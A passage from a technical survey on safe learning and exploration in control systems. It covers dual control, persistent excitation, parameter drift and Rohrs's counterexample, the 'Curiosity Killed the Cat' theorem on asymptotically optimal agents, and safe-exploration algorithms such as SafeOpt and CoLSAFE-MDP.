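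Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, found a much larger benefit in one of seven similar problems. They simulated each candidate first action 10,000 times to find the one with the lowest average cost, which counted both the errors and the size of the actions. In the problem that favoured probing, a constant push drove the system away from its target, and the mean estimate of b was zero. The cautious controller did nothing on the first step, so it learned nothing and did nothing on the second step either. Its average cost was 24.10. The best first action reduced this by 27%, to 17.60.

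In the other six problems, caution alone came within 5% of the best possible cost, and in five of them within half a percent. Ignoring uncertainty usually raised the cost more than failing to probe did. In one of those problems, the controller that ignored uncertainty had a cost of 17.18, compared with 12.53 for the cautious controller. Bar-Shalom and Tse had also designed an approximate dual controller that put an explicit value on information, and it did worse than caution alone in six of the seven problems. They attributed this to the short horizon, which leaves little time to use what a probe reveals. They added that the controller often learned b by accident, because the task required a strong action anyway.

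*Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) reached a similar conclusion in a chemical-engineering example. It compared a dual controller, which excited the plant at the start of the batch, with an ordinary adaptive controller, which learned as it went. Both came very close to the best possible performance. The dual controller needed far more computation, and the paper concluded that this plant did not require dual control.

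So probing seems very valuable when normal operation would not supply the information and enough time remains to use it. That was true in the problem with the 27% saving, and it may well be true for an aircraft that loses elevator power an hour before it has to land. However, none of these cost functions accounts for a crash. Squared error heavily penalizes a very large deviation, but the simulated system always continues to its next step.

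### Persistent excitation

Most adaptive controllers track a command and adjust their parameters to reduce the tracking error. They do not account for how much information their actions will provide, so whether they learn the true parameter values depends on which commands and disturbances occur.

Control theorists have an exact condition for this, *persistent excitation*. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov define φ as persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number κ such that

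∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ κ·I  (over every window from t to t + T)

where I is the identity matrix. Put less formally, for any way of changing the parameters, every window has to contain some minimum amount of signal that would reveal the change. One lively minute at the start does not satisfy the condition, because it must hold in every later window too.

The autopilot in the first section, which always set the elevator to δ = −2α, does not meet this condition. The pitching acceleration there was −a·α + b·δ, so lowering *a* by 2 and raising *b* by 1 adds 2α + δ to the predicted acceleration. That sum is always zero under the autopilot's rule, so the recorded data fit both sets of values equally well. A richer input can identify more parameters. A constant command is enough to identify one, and a single sine wave is enough for two.

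Good control tends to remove the excitation that a controller learns from. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) describes this for controllers that damp vibrations in flexible structures. Once the controller has damped the vibration, its learning rule has much less signal for learning about the structure.

Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that an adaptive controller can follow its commands accurately without ever learning the true parameters. They regard this as essential for safety, since the system has to behave well before learning is complete. A wrong estimate does no harm if its errors cancel out under present conditions, but the estimate may change.

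### Drift and bursting

When the data determine only some combination of parameters, noise and small disturbances can push the individual estimates in any direction that leaves the combination unchanged. Engineers call this *parameter drift*. The drift isn't visible in the output, because every set of estimates along the way fits the data equally well. But the controller computes its gains from these estimates, and the gains may eventually make the control loop unstable, so that the system starts to oscillate.

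The oscillation is a rich signal that supplies the missing data, so the estimates move back toward sensible values and the oscillation dies down. Then the drift can begin again. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) analysed such episodes, known as *bursting*, in several widely used algorithms and recommended inputs with rich spectra to prevent them. Tsakalis's *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) constructed a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation methods and derived from it a limit on their worst-case performance. Without more excitation, a better estimator from the same class would still be subject to that limit.

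A burst is unplanned exploration. The X-15's MH-96 oscillated on purpose and at a small amplitude, but nothing in an ordinary adaptive controller limits the size of a burst. In a simulation the estimates recover after the burst, but a real aircraft may break up before they do.

### Rohrs's counterexample

In the 1970s, theorists proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming, among other things, that the designer knew an upper limit on the system's complexity. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) objected that every physical system has fast behaviour that its model leaves out, such as vibration or actuator lag. They showed what can happen when an adaptive controller is subject to both these *unmodelled dynamics* and a small disturbance.

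Their simulated plant was a simple one that the controller's model covered, plus two fast, heavily damped modes that the model left out. The controller computed its action as

u = k_r·r + k_y·y

Here r is the commanded value and y is now the plant's measured output. The controller kept adjusting both gains. In steady state this plant doubles its input, so the output settles at the command whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. A constant command cannot distinguish the pairs of gains that satisfy this equation.

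The simulation started near that line, with k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65. A standard stability test on the plant's equations shows that the loop remains stable until k_y reaches about −17. The controller's model omits the fast modes, so it predicts stability for all negative values of k_y, including those below −17.

Rohrs and colleagues held the command at 2 and disturbed the output with a sine wave of amplitude 0.5. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation. Meanwhile, k_y drifted until the loop became unstable, within a simulated run of less than ten minutes.

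The learning rule causes the failure because it multiplies the error by the measured output and adds up the results over time. The disturbance appears in both signals, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the rule keeps increasing the gain a little on every cycle. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that reaches the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time. Even a constant disturbance eventually made the loop unstable.

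A command that excites the system more does not always help. When Rohrs and colleagues used a command containing a strong sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the system became unstable within 20 seconds. At that frequency the plant's response lags half a cycle behind its input, so the feedback reinforces the error. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second did not make the system unstable. Excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is roughly right, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance.

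Control engineers argued for years about what this result meant. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues' 1983 report of the same title concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs, since instability could result "with high probability". The 1985 paper applied that conclusion only to the algorithms as published, and raised the question of how the adaptive systems already in service differed from them. It recommended using the algorithms only where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, possibly by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

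In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Åström offered a different diagnosis from Rohrs's. The controller was adjusting two gains, and a constant command gave it enough information for only one. He argued that the difficulty disappears with a sufficiently large sine wave at a low enough frequency. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists the counterexample and bursting among the failures that engineers need to be able to explain and fix before they can trust the technology.

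Åström's explanation accounts well for the drift, and Rohrs and colleagues themselves saw probing inputs as apparently the only way to counteract it. Still, his remedy assumes that someone is free to choose the command. On an aircraft's final approach, for example, adding a sine wave to the command would disturb the flight path.

### Remedies that stop the drift

Engineers have several ways to prevent drift without adding excitation. A *dead zone* switches off the learning rule whenever the error is small enough that noise alone could explain it. *Projection* keeps each estimate within a range the designer fixed in advance, and *leakage* continually pulls the estimates back toward default values. The controller can also pause adaptation when the data are poor, an approach Åström summarized as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

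Parameter bounds, dead zones and leakage all depend on what the designer knows. In Rohrs's example, a bound that kept k_y above −10 would have prevented the instability, but the designer could choose −10 with confidence only after learning that the limit was near −17. A dead zone has to be wider than the error the disturbance causes, and every error inside it then goes uncorrected. Leakage can bias the estimates even when the data are good.

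The controller in the 2026 vibration study pauses adaptation instead of using leakage, which would change the learning rule. It computes a running average of the vibration's strength, weighted toward recent measurements. When the average falls below a threshold set by the user, the controller freezes its parameters and continues with fixed gains.

All of these methods keep the estimates from growing without limit, but they do not make them correct. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) notes that dead zones, projection and leakage keep the parameters bounded under disturbances but do not guarantee that they converge to their true values without persistent excitation. A frozen controller may work perfectly until conditions change. If the elevator had lost most of its power in level flight, the frozen gains might look adequate until the first hard manoeuvre.

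### Adding a limited amount of probing

Correct estimates require informative data, and if normal operation does not provide such data, someone has to add a probing signal. Industrial plants often limit probing to a special tuning mode. Åström describes a tuner that temporarily replaces the normal controller with a relay, which switches the input between two levels and makes the plant oscillate. The tuner computes suitable gains from the period and size of the oscillation, then returns the plant to ordinary control. The operator decides when to run the test, and the tuner can hold the oscillation at a chosen size by adjusting the relay. Engineers who test aircraft in flight also keep their probing signals small and brief.

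*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) tries to build such limits into the controller's planning. It uses model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the start of each plan. The controller first plans a path that serves the task, with a permitted region around it. It then looks for the most informative sequence of inputs that keeps the predicted state inside that region. The designer can choose how to measure information, for example by persistent excitation or by the expected fall in uncertainty. The paper proves that probing inputs within a set fraction of the available control range will never leave the main planning problem without a solution.

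The controller sensibly puts the task first and probes only as far as the task permits. But it predicts the effect of each probe from its current parameter estimates, so the region it may probe has to allow for errors in those estimates.

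## Can any system explore everything and survive?

Designers would like an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of a machine and learns to run it as well as possible without ever wrecking it. Many proofs in reinforcement learning theory show that an algorithm will learn to perform well across some broad class of environments, but most rely on an assumption that aircraft and chemical plants do not satisfy.

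### The assumption that no mistake is final

The assumption is *ergodicity*. An environment is ergodic if, from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Informally, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it, any mistake "can be forgiven eventually". (Usage varies. A stricter classical definition requires every fixed policy to settle into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.)

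Ergodicity makes exploration simple. An algorithm can add a bonus to every action it has rarely tried, and keep trying such actions until none are left. The system loses some time on each bad trial, but it can always get back to where it was, so over a long enough run the lost time becomes negligible.

A *trap* is a state from which a system cannot recover, whatever it does next. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to the launch pad. Moldovan and Abbeel write that most physical systems would break before an algorithm of this kind had explored them to any reasonable extent.

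In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, described by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, one button brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them before the first press. An algorithm that presses the left button with probability p gets low reward forever with probability p if the left button is the bad one, and with probability 1 − p if the right button is. One of those probabilities is at least a half, so any algorithm has at least a 50% chance of permanent low reward in one of the two cases.

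Theorists usually measure learning by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. They want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that traps make this impossible even if the agent knows its environment is one of a finite list. The two-button machine is an example with two possible environments. According to Kosoy, most methods with proven performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training.

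### How small risks accumulate

A single trial may carry very little risk. But if trial k carries an independent risk p_k of ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ··· (1 − p_n)

and this product can shrink quickly.

| Risk of ruin at trial k | Survival after 100 trials | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1/k, from the second trial on | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
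| 1/k², from the second trial on | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50.005% |

In the last row, nearly all the factors cancel, so the chance of surviving n trials is (n + 1)/(2n), which never drops below one half. In the middle row, the risk of each trial also falls toward zero, but so slowly that the chance of surviving n trials is 1/n, which approaches zero. As long as no single trial is certain to be fatal, the long-run chance of survival stays above zero only if the sum of all the risks is finite.

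A designer can therefore limit the total risk of a system's trials. If the risks of all the trials it will ever make add up to at most 1%, the system has at least a 99% chance of surviving them all, but the risk of each trial is hard to know.

The average reward per trip can hide the long-run effect of a small risk of destruction. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so a learner that maximises the average per trip will choose the direct route. On that route, the robot makes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of about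 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

### A more lenient goal

Regret never forgives an early mistake. A theorist could ask for less, namely that the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this goal. Let V_t be the future reward that the agent's policy can expect at step t, and V*_t the most that any policy could expect from the same position. Both count later rewards for less, and both lie between 0 and 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

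V*_t − V_t → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average gap has to vanish:

(1/t) · Σ (V*_k − V_k) → 0, summing over steps k = 1 to t

An agent that makes a serious mistake at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on forever fails the strong test but can pass the weak one.

Both definitions are lenient about traps. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent counts as optimal even if it has led itself into a "hell" it cannot leave, since no other policy would do better from there. A controller that has wrecked its aircraft could still meet this standard. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, therefore advises skepticism about asymptotic optimality.

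### The theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020; published version 2021) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that meeting even this lenient standard puts an agent in considerable danger. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every *computable* environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

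The one assumption about the agent's true environment, called *No Heaven*, is that the agent's expected future reward does not approach the maximum of 1. The environment may still give the maximum reward on infinitely many steps, but it cannot give nearly the maximum almost all the time from some point on.

By Theorem 1, if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, happen or become inaccessible.

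"Inaccessible" has an exact meaning here. E remains accessible if there are

- a computable rule for choosing actions,
- a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring forever,
- a number of steps k, and
- a fixed probability ε greater than zero,

such that following the rule for k steps from that situation would cause E with probability at least ε. If no such combination exists, E has become inaccessible. Theorem 2 gives a similar result for weakly optimal agents, except that the situation has to recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

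The proof assumes that the agent stops exploring too soon. For example, the agent might command full nose-down elevator in cruising flight four times and then never again, although it keeps returning to cruise. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the fifth such command, then give the maximum reward forever. A program can compute this environment, so the guarantee covers it. The agent never gives the fifth command, so its observations fit both environments equally well.

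In the second environment, the best policy in cruise is to give the command, which has a value of 1. Because of the No Heaven assumption, the value of the agent's policy stays below 1 by a margin that does not shrink to zero. The agent is then not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee, so it must give the command infinitely often. The same argument extends to longer manoeuvres one step at a time, and Cohen and colleagues call the result the "Try Everything" lemma.

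If some manoeuvre destroys the aircraft with probability at least ε whenever the agent performs it in cruise, the chance of surviving n such manoeuvres is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Spacing the trials further apart only delays the loss of the aircraft. To get the survival rates in the table's last row, the agent would have to make the manoeuvre less dangerous each time, but the lemma requires it to keep performing the dangerous version.

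### Why "incapacitated"?

If E is the destruction of the agent, the theorem implies that the agent can survive only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation. They concede that the word would be odd for a chess program, which cannot destroy itself anyway. But a person or an autopilot acts in the real world, where nearly any useful capacity can also do harm. They note that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous for this reason. Similarly, an autopilot probably cannot fly an aircraft without also being able to crash it.

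The mathematical definition is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, though. It covers a case where a mechanical stop makes an explosion inaccessible by keeping a valve from opening dangerously far, which an engineer would call protection. It also covers a world in which the greatest available risk falls as 1/k², because no fixed ε then works, even though the risk never reaches zero.

### Do such agents exist?

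Theorem 1 would apply to no agent if strong asymptotic optimality were impossible. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least for any computable way of discounting later rewards. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq avoids the 2011 result by choosing at random when to explore, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more.

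Two other agents, BayesExp and one based on Thompson sampling, meet the weak standard. The Thompson sampling agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain enough information. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it considers them very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

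Cohen and colleagues ran all three agents on a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps. The grid is tiny and the traps are dense, so the test illustrates the theorem but does not indicate how quickly a real machine would meet disaster. Cohen and colleagues' own alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a supervisor.

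### How much the theorem rules out

An engineer would dismiss the imagined environment because nothing in aerodynamics suggests that a fifth nose-down command will bring permanently high reward. A reader raised this objection in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, arguing that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so a real agent can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that one can be fairly sure about physics, but replied that "more realistic forms of uncertainty" still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

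Both seem right. Physics rules out the reward for the fifth command, so an agent need not try everything. But the agent cannot determine from physics whether a particular damaged wing will stall at 240 knots. The theorem does not apply to an agent that knows enough to rule out most computable environments, though that agent still faces the two-button problem in situations its knowledge does not cover.

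The theorem also shows only that destruction or incapacitation comes eventually, which could mean after a million years, whereas a damaged airliner has to land within hours. But asymptotic optimality has no time limit either, so it is of little use on a flight of that length. Ordinary controllers also cannot achieve it, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic computer program can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. For any such program, someone could write an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the one the program chooses.

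The theorem shows that a designer should not want an autopilot that is certain to find the best policy whatever world it is in. It does not predict that a learning autopilot will crash. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Agents that stop exploring

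A cautious controller turns off because it ignores the future value of information. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, fully accounts for that value. It assigns a starting probability, or *prior*, to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal.

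Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Orseau called this the "good enough effect", as Leike reports in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). At some point, the agent expects to gain less from further exploration than it would lose by exploring.

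Cohen and colleagues give a small example. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it never pays at all. The agent starts with a probability of one half that action 1 never pays, and one quarter that it pays already. Each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying action 1 once at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

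which beats the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, or about 99%. Another trial is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent will never find out, and will earn half of what it could for the rest of its existence.

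A strange prior can prevent exploration altogether. Leike and Hutter constructed one that gives high probability to a world in which any departure from a chosen routine brings zero reward forever. For example, if the routine is always worth more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 99% belief in that world makes every departure look worse. Experience cannot correct the belief, because an agent that keeps to the routine sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary world.

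Adding exploration can fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. But an agent that explores enough to become asymptotically optimal is subject to the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, who therefore consider it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring. The conflict disappears only where every mistake is recoverable. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent that looks ever further ahead becomes strongly optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes.

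In the online discussion, a commenter asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayesian agents. Cohen answered that a Bayesian agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance, because its behaviour depends entirely on its prior and almost any policy is the best one under some prior.

### Where safety can come from

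If an algorithm cannot get safety from exploration itself, the designer has to supply it by other means, such as prior knowledge. Another commenter in the discussion pointed out that people trying an unfamiliar food don't know whether they will like it, but are confident that it won't kill them. The one-degree elevator test at a safe height is similar. The model can be uncertain about the result of such a trial, but it has to predict lasting harm reliably. Plaut and colleagues list methods that start with knowledge of either exactly which actions are catastrophic or one fully safe policy. Several methods in the next section need less prior knowledge, but assume that similar actions have similar effects.

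The designer can also restrict the goal. Moldovan and Abbeel give up on exploring everything and allow only policies from which the system can probably return. A policy is δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the system, a return policy exists that brings it home with probability at least δ. They compare this to a novice who flies a model helicopter so close to the ground that it would land safely if switched off.

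The same return policy has to work across the plausible models. Suppose the way home is up in one model and left in another, and each model has a probability of one half. A way home exists in both, but a system that sets out will not know which way it is. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it excludes some safe exploration. δ must also be chosen carefully, because a 99% chance of return on each outing can leave only a 37% chance of surviving 100 outings.

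The remaining source of safety is outside help, which Cohen favours. "Exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", he wrote in the discussion, and he advised leaving it to a person or some other trusted party. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can approach a mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some errors can't be undone. Their proof also needs an assumption about similarity, that what the agent learns in one state carries over to nearby states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains why some such assumption is probably necessary. Without one, a wrong action in any state could be catastrophic, so the agent would have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible even with a mentor to ask.

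## How can a system widen its known safe region step by step?

If a damaged aircraft flies comfortably at 260 knots, it will almost certainly fly at 259 as well. Many algorithms for safe exploration rely on this kind of inference, which assumes that safety changes only gradually. They start from a small region that the designer knows to be safe, measure near its edge, use the result to certify a little more, and repeat. Test pilots expand a new aircraft's flight envelope in much the same way, flying slightly faster each time and studying the data before going further.

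The known safe region is the certified part. It is usually smaller than the truly safe region, and it contains nothing unsafe as long as the assumptions hold.

### An example without noise

Let x measure how far a controller has moved some setting from its tested value, and suppose the true safety margin is

margin = 2 − 0.8x

The setting is safe while the margin is at least zero, so the limit is at x = 2.5. The controller does not know this formula, but it can measure the margin at whatever setting it is using. Its designer has also assumed a steepest slope L, which means that the margin never changes by more than L when x changes by 1. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) A margin of m measured at x then guarantees safety up to

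x + m/L

With L = 1, measuring at 0 gives a margin of 2 and certifies every setting up to 2. At 2 the margin is 0.4, which certifies up to 2.4. At 2.4 it is 0.08, which certifies up to 2.48. Each measurement covers four fifths of the remaining distance to the limit, so the controller keeps approaching it without crossing it.

Other choices of L give very different results:

| Assumed steepest slope | First measurement certifies up to | Measurements needed to certify up to 2.48 |
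|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | none (the first one certifies unsafe settings) |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 58 |

With L = 0.5, the controller would classify a setting of 4 as safe, although the true margin there is −1.2. If it moved to the edge of its supposedly safe region, it would cross the limit on its second trial. An L that is too large keeps the system safe but makes the known safe region grow more slowly.

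The controller in this example measures how much margin is left and takes shorter steps as the margin shrinks. This is an advantage over the controller that slowed a damaged aircraft in steps of 10 knots. That controller could detect only that the aircraft was still flying, so each successful step made the next one riskier. Measuring the margin requires a quantity that gives warning before the system reaches the limit. For a stall, that might be the difference between the current angle of attack and the critical one, but damage can change the critical angle too.

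### Allowing for noise

Real measurements contain errors. At x = 2 the true margin is 0.4, and a reading that is 0.2 too high would lead the controller to certify settings up to 2.6, which is past the limit. The controller therefore has to subtract a safety allowance from each reading.

Suppose the controller needs an allowance of 0.1 for measurement error, so it can establish only a lower bound that is 0.1 below the true margin. The first three measurements then certify up to 1.9, 2.28 and about 2.36. Progress stops at 2.375, where the true margin is 0.1 and the lower bound is zero. To go further, the controller has to measure more accurately, so the last part of the safe region takes the most readings to certify. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 readings cuts the typical error to a fifth, and reducing the allowance to 0.02 moves the stopping point to 2.475.

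### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this procedure into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which searches for the best setting while testing only those certified as safe. The designer supplies the slope L, a threshold h, and a finite list of settings, at least one of which is known to be safe. An unknown function f gives the performance of each setting, and a setting x is safe if f(x) ≥ h.

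SafeOpt estimates f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Each measurement makes curves that pass far from it less probable, so the remaining curves agree closely near tested settings and spread out further away. A function called the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two settings should resemble each other. For every setting, the process gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), from which SafeOpt builds a confidence interval:

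μ(x) ± √β · σ(x)

The interval runs from l(x) to u(x), and the factor β controls how cautious it is. SafeOpt keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps all the earlier ones, so the intervals can shrink but never widen.

In every round it computes three sets, where d(x, x′) is the distance between two settings:

- The *safe set* contains every x′ for which some previously certified x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is the rule from the worked example, with the lower end of the interval in place of the exact margin.
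- The *expanders* are the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set. A setting x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′, so that a result at the top of its interval would certify something new.
- The *maximisers* are the safe settings that could still be the best, because u(x) is at least as high as the largest lower end in the safe set.

SafeOpt then tests whichever expander or maximiser has the widest interval. It needs the expanders because it may have to test mediocre settings before it can certify a very good one as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting whose interval has the highest upper end. In simulations that rule sometimes got stuck, because it never tested the low-performing settings at the edge of the safe region that would have allowed it to expand the region further.

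SafeOpt comes with a theorem. For any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tests is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it has found a setting within ε of the best one that it could have reached safely. The theorem has four conditions. The starting settings must be safe, f must never be steeper than L, and the measurement noise must be bounded and average zero. The fourth condition is a bound B on the norm of f, a single number that measures how strongly f varies relative to what the kernel leads one to expect. (Formally, it is the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

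The guarantee covers the whole run, however long, but it requires wide intervals. The paper sets

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

where t is the round and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. Even with B = γ = 1 and δ = 5%, the interval in round 10 extends about 211 standard deviations each way. An algorithm with intervals that wide would hardly expand its safe set at all.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. They wanted to find electrode configurations that strongly activate the leg muscles, without trying poor ones that may be painful and set back rehabilitation. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations, whereas a standard optimiser soon chose unsafe ones.

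### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Their quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, had to move one metre sideways within a five-second test. The algorithm adjusted two controller gains, choosing from 10,000 possible combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It started from a poor but stable pair and treated any pair that performed significantly worse as unsafe.

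The quadrotor experiments used a version of the algorithm without the constant L. It certified a pair of gains whenever the lower end of that pair's own interval was above the threshold. The interval extended two standard deviations each way, replacing the theoretical one. In 30 flights, the algorithm found gains that gave a smooth, fast response and never tested a pair below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the most uncertain pair, which makes the quadrotor unstable.

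In a later experiment, reported in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a different controller and measured its performance by how closely the quadrotor followed the commanded position. When they defined safety by this measure alone, the algorithm moved toward very aggressive settings that amplified sensor noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The tracking error had given no adequate warning, because aggressive control follows a command closely until it becomes unstable.

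They then added a second constraint that the quadrotor must never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second. With both constraints, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe region before it violated either. It found a better controller by increasing the damping, which let the quadrotor respond slightly faster without rotating too fast.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also used the same method to widen the range of speeds at which a quadrotor could fly safely. After tuning the controller on a circle flown at 1 metre per second, they added speed as an input to the model. They then repeatedly chose the highest speed at which they could use the model to certify at least one pair of settings as safe. The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second without exceeding its limits on tracking error and rotation. The best settings changed as speed increased, and the aggressive ones that worked well at low speed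 became unsafe at high speed.

### Getting back as well as getting there

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, whatever it tested before. To reach a new state, however, a vehicle has to travel through the states in between, and it has to be able to leave again. The flat floor of a crater may be safe for a planetary rover to stand on, but the rover will be trapped there if it can descend the slope and not climb back out.

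Research on this problem predates SafeOpt. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) classes work by Hans and colleagues (2008) and by Moldovan and Abbeel among methods that assume a recovery policy. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the Gaussian-process approach to systems that move between a finite number of states. Such methods do not need to assume ergodicity, meaning that every mistake is recoverable, because they check for a way back before entering each new state.

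Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use three tests in their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP. A state joins the known safe region only if

- a nearby state in the region has enough margin to certify it,
- the system can reach it in one step from the region, and
- a path through certified states leads from it back to the region.

The algorithm also keeps an optimistic region of states that might be safe. It travels to the most uncertain state on the known region's border with the optimistic region, takes measurements on the way, and recomputes both regions. Once the uncertainty is small enough, it stops exploring and collects reward inside the known region.

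CoLSAFE-MDP uses a weighted average of nearby measurements instead of a Gaussian process. Each update is fast, but the average mixes states with different margins, which causes an error that more data cannot remove. In simulations, Murali and colleagues assumed a slope of 0.08 per grid cell, averaged over a radius of one cell, and allowed a failure probability of 5%. On a grid of 400 cells, their formula gives an error bound of about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and the bound never falls below 0.08.

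Murali and colleagues tested CoLSAFE-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes above 29 degrees. The algorithm explored without a violation in 0.79 seconds of computing time, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and violated the limit once. They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states, almost three times as many as the earlier method did. But a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so that comparison contains an error.

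The theorem behind CoLSAFE-MDP guarantees safety with the chosen probability if the slope L is right and the designer knows exactly where each action leads. The Martian test used the same L of 0.08 as the artificial grid. Using that value on real terrain means assuming, for instance, that a 25-degree slope never steepens to 29 degrees within one cell. The algorithm also needs more iterations than the earlier method. This trade-off suits a slow computer but is less suitable for a rover, since every extra iteration can mean extra driving.

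### Certifying only what the task needs

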